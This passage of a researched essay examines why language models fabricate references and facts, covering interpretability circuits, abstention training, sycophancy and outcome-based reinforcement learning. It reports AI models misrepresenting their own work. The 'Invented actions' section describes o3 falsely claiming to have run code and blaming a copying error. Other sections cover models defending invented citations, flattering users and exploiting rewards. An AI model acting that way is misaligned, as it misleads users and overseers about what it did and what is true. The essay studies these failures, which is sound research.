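1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards a reply such as "I apologize".
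2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned about the person, features specific to that person activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. Those features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, which lets the model answer.

All four steps occur with Michael Jordan, and Haiku answers "Basketball", but the process stops after the second step with Batkin. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes answered with words like "Underspecified".

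The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to name one. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly. When the researchers weakened these features enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy. So familiarity with Karpathy's name seems to have kept Haiku from declining, even though it could not supply a correct paper. Only the authorship was false in this case, but the same failure could produce an invented title.

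GPT-4's legal answers fit this account fairly well. If familiar names suppress abstention, the model should abstain least often on the most prominent cases. In Dahl and colleagues' tests, when GPT-4 didn't give the right citation, it was least likely to abstain on Supreme Court cases, which are the most prominent. But nobody has traced this circuit in GPT-4, and other differences between the courts could produce the same pattern.

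The researchers describe several limits to the Haiku evidence. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. Most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the diagram leaves out part of the mechanism.

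### Replications and challenges

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for known and unknown names in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1. The features worked across basketball players, films, cities and songs. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma decline almost every question about unknown entities, with weaker effects in the other two models. The researchers had found the features using the base model, but the same features also changed how often the chat model declined. This suggests that models learn to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones in pretraining, and that tuning connects this information to declining to answer.

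That connection may be weak. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the smaller Gemma about invented things such as the capital of "Norlandia". A simple classifier perfectly separated these from real ones using the model's internal activity. But amplifying a feature for unrecognised names up to 50 times did not make the model decline more often, which seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' findings. This is possibly because the feature is in layer 22 of 26, while the earlier study found the clearest ones around layer 9. A change in layer 22 may come too late in the computation to affect the answer.

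Galeone and colleagues also compared the direction in the model's activity that best marked an entity as fake with the direction that produced a refusal. The two were about 83 degrees apart, almost at right angles, and instruction tuning had hardly changed the angle. Steering the model along a direction slightly closer to the refusal direction made it decline 73% and 60% of questions about two groups of fake entities, with few false refusals. The information could therefore help the model decline, but the model made little use of it by default.

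A larger study, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It tested ten models on answerable and unanswerable questions and, before each reply, compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The difference separated the two kinds of question with an average AUC of 0.81, but on 27% of the unanswerable questions the tendency to answer was still stronger.

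In these models, the components that favoured answering mostly acted in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "control failure rather than a knowledge failure". In Haiku, by contrast, declining is the default and familiarity overrides it. Both accounts could be right about different models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models often decline when asked about people they don't recognise, while others always write a confident biography.

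Researchers can also overestimate what a model's internal activity reveals. A classifier trained to predict errors from that activity might rely only on the question, for instance by learning that questions about recent years usually get wrong answers. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, checked for this by comparing such classifiers with others that were given only the question. On Kazei's own set of questions, using internal activity added at most about 3 percentage points to the accuracy of predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, which is within the noise. On two public trivia sets, the improvement for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points, 5.7 times Qwen's improvement on one set and 2.2 times on the other.

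Kazei notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had answered confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This training could explain the difference, though the models differ in many other ways.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing invented references, with prompts that included requests for citations and questions about court cases. Simple classifiers applied to Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity as it wrote detected fabricated names, dates and citations with an AUC of 0.87. This partly answers the objection about timing, because the signal is present while the model writes the fabrication. But classifiers trained on one model also detected fabrications in text written by other models, so they may respond to what fabricated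 text generally looks like rather than to what a particular model knows.

Developers can probably teach abstention, but not perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the activity of the components they had identified and used it to decide when the model should abstain. These decisions were right 12 percentage points more often than the model's, and the network wrongly abstained on 13% of answerable questions instead of 32%. But the unanswerable questions in these tests had no definite answer or lacked the text needed to answer them. The gain may not apply to requests for references, where a correct answer often exists but the model hasn't learned it.

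### Defending an earlier mistake

An assistant may also vouch for a fabrication after producing it, as ChatGPT did with Varghese. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) tested whether models defend mistakes they can recognise elsewhere. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 each on whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

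The models usually answered yes or no first and then justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, wrongly said that 10,733 was not prime and gave its factors as 3 and 3,577. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 was divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly said no. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

| Model | Wrong answers | False justifications rejected in a new conversation |
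|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 87% |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 67% | 94% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were keeping their text consistent with what they had already written. Published text rarely includes discarded drafts, so models are trained on few examples of someone making a mistake and then correcting it. Asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to think step by step before answering greatly reduced the errors, which supports this explanation, though it also gave the models more steps in which to work out the answer.

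The recognition rates may be too high, because the follow-up questions tested only false claims, and a model inclined to say "no" would do well on them. Even so, GPT-3.5 rejected only 37% of its false factors. The tasks also did not include citations, and models may lack the same ability there. In Dahl and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 usually confirmed invented appeals cases even when it had given no earlier answer, while GPT-4 rarely did. So an earlier answer isn't needed to explain why GPT-3.5 would confirm a fake case, but it might be needed for GPT-4.

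The user in these experiments expressed no preference about primes or flights, so sycophancy does not explain the false justifications. Sycophancy can involve a similar gap between what a model can detect and what it outputs. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, in twelve open models. Many of the heads that distinguished true statements from false ones also responded when a user stated a false belief. Silencing these shared heads in the smaller Gemma raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements hardly changed. When Meta updated the tuning of its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, sycophancy fell tenfold but the shared heads remained, so the tuning had apparently changed how the model used the signal rather than removing it.

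To find out why a model vouches for a fake citation, researchers could change the conversation and see when the assurances become less frequent.

| Change | The model is defending earlier text | The model is pleasing the user | The model can't tell that it's fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in a new conversation | Fewer assurances | Little change | Little change |
| Attribute the citation to another model | Fewer assurances | Little change | Little change |
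| Say that the user hopes it is fake | Little change | Fewer assurances | Little change |

Some evidence for the second row comes from other kinds of question. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models became more confident when they could see their own earlier answer, and that the effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Real cases can mix all three causes. A model that can't tell whether a citation is fake may be especially easily swayed by its own earlier text or the user's hopes.

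### Whether fabrication is lying

Lying requires believing that a statement is false and intending the listener to accept it. GPT-4 provides the best case for calling some invented references lies. It produced fake titles, but when asked directly whether they existed, it was less likely to say yes than it was for real titles. Most people would say a colleague had lied if he cited a paper and privately admitted that it didn't exist. Pandey also found overlap between the attention heads involved in sycophancy and those involved in stating a falsehood when instructed to.

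But an AUC of 0.887 shows only that fake titles tended to get fewer "yes" answers than real ones, not that GPT-4 consistently denied they existed. The author question is even weaker evidence of lying, because it detects fakes by the model's inconsistent answers, which Ren and colleagues don't count as lies. None of the reference experiments measured intent, and Pandey uses "lying" only for an internal signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

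Indifference to truth, which Liang and colleagues tried to measure in *Machine Bullshit*, requires no such belief. It describes the Karpathy answer quite well, since Haiku named a plausible paper after familiarity had suppressed the "can't answer" features. It also fits models that answer despite having a usable signal of their own ignorance. However, a completely indifferent model would be as willing to name a paper by Batson as one by Karpathy, and Haiku was not. Its answers depended on whether it seemed to know, although its test for this was poor.

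Kazei prefers the term "confabulation", defined as reconstruction from patterns that the model does not recognise as wrong. The word comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe them. Many invented references fit this definition. Agrawal and colleagues found that fake titles often combined parts of several real ones, and the nonexistent book that GPT-4 attributed to Hillier and Lieberman is a sensible reconstruction from a real one. The term fits less well when a model rejects its own claim in a new conversation. Not every false answer fills a gap, either. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), nine models had given the correct concept a probability of at least 20% in 16% to 47% of their hallucinated answers.

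Confabulation probably best describes most invented references from the weaker assistants, whose answers barely distinguished real titles from fake ones. For GPT-4, indifference often seems closer, because the model had some information about which titles were fake and cited them anyway. Calling a particular reference a lie would require evidence that the model consistently denied the reference existed when asked neutrally, and that it cited the reference in order to be believed. An assistant's false claim to have checked a database might be a better candidate for a lie, but it would need the same evidence, starting with whether the model represents that it never made the search.

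## Whether models trained on checked outcomes fabricate differently

In April 2025, GPT-4o drew complaints for flattering its users after an update, and OpenAI's new reasoning model o3 drew complaints for making things up. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* covers both, with a section headed "o3 The Source Fabricator". OpenAI had trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on its reasoning, probably using many tasks with checkable answers. The contrast might suggest that training on human preferences and training on checked outcomes produce different faults.

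*Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a 2026 essay, comes closest to stating this as a general rule. It matches four kinds of training to four kinds of misbehaviour. Training on human text leads to human vices, such as spite and jealousy. Training on human approval leads to "glazing", or sycophancy. Training on automatic checks leads to a "literal genie" that does whatever satisfies the check, including cheating. Training on another language model's approval leads to a "trickster" that lies when the judge might be fooled.

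The essay therefore supports only half of the popular division, since it links approval with flattery but links lying with model judges rather than automatic checks. Its author also expects a single model to show several of these faults, because developers now combine automatic checks with model judges. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Zvi quotes a more sweeping claim by Benjamin Todd, that language models are "aligned by default" while agents trained with reinforcement learning exploit their rewards by default.

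*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds theoretical support for the link between approval and flattery. It traces the effect to biases in the preference data and works out when optimising against a reward model increases agreement more than truthfulness. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that preference training itself also makes models assert things by default, including citations, because raters penalise refusals and admissions of uncertainty. The studies of raters and reward models mostly support this argument, although InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to reward humility.

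Blaming outcome training for fabrication could mean that it is the only cause, that it increases fabrication, or that it causes a different kind. Mata and the citation audits already show that it is not the only cause. Testing the other two claims requires comparing models.

### OpenAI's question tests

OpenAI has tested both kinds of model on two sets of factual questions. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions with short answers, and PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people. For each set, OpenAI reports how often the model answered correctly and how often it hallucinated.

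The figures below for o1, o3 and o4-mini come from the system card (a safety report) that OpenAI published with o3 in April 2025. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the SimpleQA figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* and the PersonQA figures from *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. The "no answer" columns are 100% minus the two published rates, which assumes that both rates are shares of all questions.

| Model | Reasoning model | PersonQA correct | PersonQA false | PersonQA no answer | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA false | SimpleQA no answer |
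|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 28% | 52% | 20% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 78% | 19% | 3% | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| o1 | Yes | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | Yes | 59% | 33% | 8% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, gave more false answers than any of the three reasoning models. GPT-4.5, also not a reasoning model, did about as well as o1. In an earlier test, o1 gave 55% correct and 20% false answers, so differences of a few points mean little. On SimpleQA, o4-mini did worst, but it is a small model, and OpenAI expects small models to know less and hallucinate more. These results don't support the claim that outcome training generally produces more false answers.

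Accuracy and fabrication can rise together, as they did from o1 to o3 on PersonQA. Out of every 100 questions, o1 answered 63, with 47 right and 16 wrong, while o3 answered 92, with 59 right and 33 wrong. So o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. That means 41% of the 29 additional answers were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers. OpenAI says o3 "tends to make more claims overall" but that the cause needs more research.

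If o1 skipped the questions it was least sure about, a model with the same knowledge that answered nearly everything would also have a higher false-answer rate than o1. But o1 and o3 both had outcome training, so comparing them can't show whether that training made o3 more willing to answer.

GPT-5 shows the opposite change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists the older model that each GPT-5 model succeeds, and Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* collects results for these pairs, obtained without web search. The older models score somewhat differently here than in the table above, possibly because OpenAI had updated them.

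| Model | Correct | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, its successor | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The small reasoning model gave almost two-thirds fewer false answers than o4-mini because it declined to answer half of the questions, although it scored no higher on this measure of knowledge. A reasoning model can therefore learn to abstain, and outcome training did not make it unavoidable that o4-mini would almost never do so.

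### Longer answers

The models rank differently when the answers are longer. OpenAI also measured hallucination on LongFact, which asks for long factual answers, and on FActScore, which asks for biographies. Judging by the order of the bars in OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, o3 hallucinated at a rate of 24.2% on FActScore, against 5.6% for GPT-4o. On the two LongFact sets, o3's rates were 5.9% and 7.9%, against about 1% for GPT-4o.

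This is the best support in OpenAI's figures for the claim that outcome training produces more fabrication. The reversal may occur because a short question determines which fact the model must supply, whereas a model writing a biography chooses what to include. A model that makes more claims will reach obscure details sooner. OpenAI made that observation about o3 on PersonQA but didn't test whether it explains the biography results.

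The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* gives similar error rates for GPT-4o (20.6%) and o3 (22%) in typical chats, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5 and 4.8% for its thinking version. (The article reports a 26% improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and 65% from o3 to the thinking version, but its own rates imply 44% and 78%.) So GPT-4o did worse than o3 on short questions, about the same in chats and much better on biographies.

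Progress since then has been uneven. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* reports major errors in 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses, 8.8% of GPT-5.1's and 5.8% of GPT-5.2's. An AI grader with web access marked answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, so these rates can't be compared with SimpleQA scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison. Comparing each model with a recent predecessor is reasonable for a developer, but it leaves the newest models harder to connect with GPT-4o.

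### What else differs between these models

The models in each of these comparisons differ in more than their training method. GPT-4.5 gave false answers to 19% of PersonQA questions and GPT-4o to 52%. Neither is a reasoning model, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between o1 and o3. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* attributes lower hallucination rates to scaling up unsupervised learning, or pretraining. A larger model trained on more text can store more facts, so differences in size and data can easily hide any effect of later training.

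Search tools also greatly reduce hallucination. In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the bar that seems to belong to o3 shows a rate of 5.7% on biographies, down from 24.2% without browsing. Comparing an older assistant without search to a reasoning model with search would therefore make outcome training look much better than it is.

Reasoning models usually receive preference training as well as training on checked outcomes. The published recipe for DeepSeek's R1 includes both. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested reasoning models on contradictory mathematics problems and found that preference optimisation made them more likely to go along with the false premise, a form of flattery. A fault in a finished reasoning model could come from either kind of training, or from an interaction between them.

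### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess

In theory, outcome training should discourage abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than giving a passable answer that contains fabrications. The ten tests include SWE-bench, where a program must pass prepared tests. Outcome training can use the same kind of test as a reward.

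Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is $t$, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for a guess with a probability $p$ of being right is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) Some standardised exams for people have used penalties of this kind, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

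The ranking of the two small OpenAI models depends on the scoring rule. If only correct answers count, o4-mini scores 24 points per 100 questions and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scores 22. If each wrong answer also loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

An automatic check rewards a guess in proportion to its chance of being right, while a rater who doesn't check rewards it for looking believable.

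| Scoring | Average score for a guess | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check, no penalty | $p$ | 0 |
| Automatic check, penalty for errors | $(p-t)/(1-t)$ | 0 |
| Rater who never checks | The same high score whatever $p$ is | Lower, if the rater finds it unhelpful |

For obscure sources, approval from raters who don't check encourages fabrication more than a strict automatic check does. If a model is asked for a court case it hasn't learned, an invented name, volume and page will almost never match a real case. An automatic check would therefore give almost no reward for inventing one, while a rater who didn't check might give it full marks. But when there are only a few possible answers, or a mathematics problem is moderately hard, a guess often succeeds, and right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing.

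Outcome training has mostly been used for mathematics and programming, and checking the final answer does not detect false statements in the explanation. Whether this training increases fabricated citations therefore depends on whether models that learn to guess in those subjects also guess on factual questions.

Outcome training can also reduce some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, reliably counts letters by spelling the word out. Reasoning helps here because the answer can be worked out from the prompt, but it can't produce a birthday or page number that the model never learned.

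### Training the same model on checked answers

The best way to isolate the effect of outcome training is to test a model before and after training it on checked answers. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) did this with four open models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Two were already tuned assistants (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and the other two were base models.

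The training problems came from a set of about 40,000 competition mathematics questions. A correct final answer earned one point, and anything else earned nothing. The prompts invited the model to reply "I don't know", but in ordinary training that reply never earned a point.

They then gave the models questions that have no answer. Some were mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located. After the training, every model abstained less often on all three sets of questions. On a set of word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before the training and 8% afterwards.

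In one example, a set of consecutive positive integers is on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 and 7/17. The researchers had removed the information that the numbers start at 1. A model with ordinary outcome training made the unsupported assumption that there were 18 numbers, calculated carefully from there and answered 37.

This is good evidence that right-or-wrong rewards can make a model invent answers more often, at least on this kind of question. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 70% of the impossible word problems even before outcome training, which greatly weakened an already limited ability to abstain.

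Song and colleagues repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows how often each model correctly declined after training.

| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
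| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The change worked for all but the smallest model, which needed 30% unanswerable problems in its training data before it abstained often. It also reduced accuracy somewhat, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falling from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. Faulty training data may explain part of that loss. o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and a manual check found that about 13% of a sample were faulty. Some of these could still be solved, so training on them would have taught the model to decline problems it could answer.

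The high scores on factual questions need some caution because all five sets of answerable questions were mathematics, so a model that had learned to decline almost any factual question would also have scored 99%. Nobody could have answered the factual questions, whereas a request for a reference usually has an answer that the model may not know. The study shows that the reward determines whether outcome training weakens or strengthens abstention, but it doesn't show how often either version would invent a source.

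Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, also report harm from outcome training. They find that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning significantly increases hallucination, and they attribute this to features of the learning process, including unstable updates, the randomness that training encourages in the model's output, and training's tendency to settle on wrong solutions that look good. They propose adding factual accuracy to the training. If they are right, rewarding abstention would remove only some of the causes.

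### Rewarding admitted uncertainty

Work in 2026 has treated abstention as a direct training goal. *I-CALM* (2026) concerns incentives for models to abstain based on their confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares two approaches on short factual questions without search. One trains the model to decide when to abstain, and the other uses calibrated confidence scores to select which answers to give. Both trade off answering more questions against making fewer errors.

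The same paper points out that an automatic checker that accepts only answers on a prepared list will mark a correct answer as wrong if it uses a name missing from the list. A reward with a heavy penalty for errors would then teach the model to abstain on questions it can answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to admit its faults after answering. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports results from five tests of hallucination. The model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to hallucinations that hadn't occurred in another 11% of cases, or about a fifth of the cases without one.

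A confession doesn't prevent a fabrication, but it would have helped a lawyer who asked whether Varghese was real. A model can only confess to errors it has information about. The high confession rate suggests that this model often had such information, though frequent false confessions make the signal less reliable.

### Invented actions

The clearest sign of a different kind of fabrication comes from *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. People and AI agents held conversations with o3, and Transluce searched the transcripts for false accounts of what the model had done. o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so in these conversations.

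In one conversation, o3 claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave a number it claimed to have tested with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. Transluce also compared OpenAI's models and found that false claims of having used a code tool were more common in the reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

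A model may cite a fake article because it has never learned which articles exist. But a model that falsely claims to have run a program doesn't need knowledge of the world to avoid the error, because the conversation contains no program and no output. In that respect, an invented action is more like closed-domain fabrication. Invented actions are also harder for users to check than invented sources, because anyone can look up an article but a user usually can't see whether a calculation took place.

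Transluce suggested that outcome rewards could contribute, because a model rewarded for correct answers gets no reward for saying that it can't solve a problem. It also suggested that the loss of earlier reasoning could contribute. OpenAI removes a reasoning model's hidden reasoning from the conversation after each answer. If the user then asks how the model got its result, the model no longer has the record and must either say so or make up an account. The GPT models had no hidden reasoning to remove, so comparing them with the reasoning models can't separate the two possible causes.

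By solving problems with tools, a reasoning model may also have learned that a reliable answer normally follows a program's output. Without the tools, it might still write as though it had used them. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* mentions similar behaviour in R1, which sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is looking at documentation when search is turned off.

Older assistants also claimed to have done things they had not done, though Transluce's comparison suggests that the behaviour is more common in OpenAI's reasoning models. In Mata, for example, ChatGPT claimed to have double-checked Varghese. If Willison's guess is right, imitating human text was enough to produce that claim.

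Reasoning models still invent sources and facts. In the finance audit, o1-preview invented references about as often as GPT-4o. Peter Wildeford, a user quoted by Zvi, complained that o3 tried to sneak fabricated information into email drafts. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes newer models as often "just bullshitting" on conceptual and writing tasks that are hard to check. It suggests that some training environments may reward the appearance of success, but that the poor work on hard-to-check tasks probably has partly separate causes.

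Training on false answers doesn't necessarily make a model deceptive in general. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B argue whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. The model chose wrongly 29% of the time. They trained copies of it on either its correct or its incorrect arguments, and both had nearly identical effects on unrelated tests of honesty. Even when they selected persuasive false arguments that conflicted with the model's internal information, the effects elsewhere were weak. The task was narrow, but the result is a reason not to treat o3's claims about its laptop as proof of a broader tendency to deceive.

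Sycophancy doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of model either. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* found that GPT-5.2, at the high reasoning setting, accepted the false premise in 36% of the paper's contradictory problems. Feng, Chen and colleagues, in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning generally reduced sycophancy in final answers, but that models sometimes still agreed with the user and justified it with one-sided arguments, logical inconsistencies or calculation errors.
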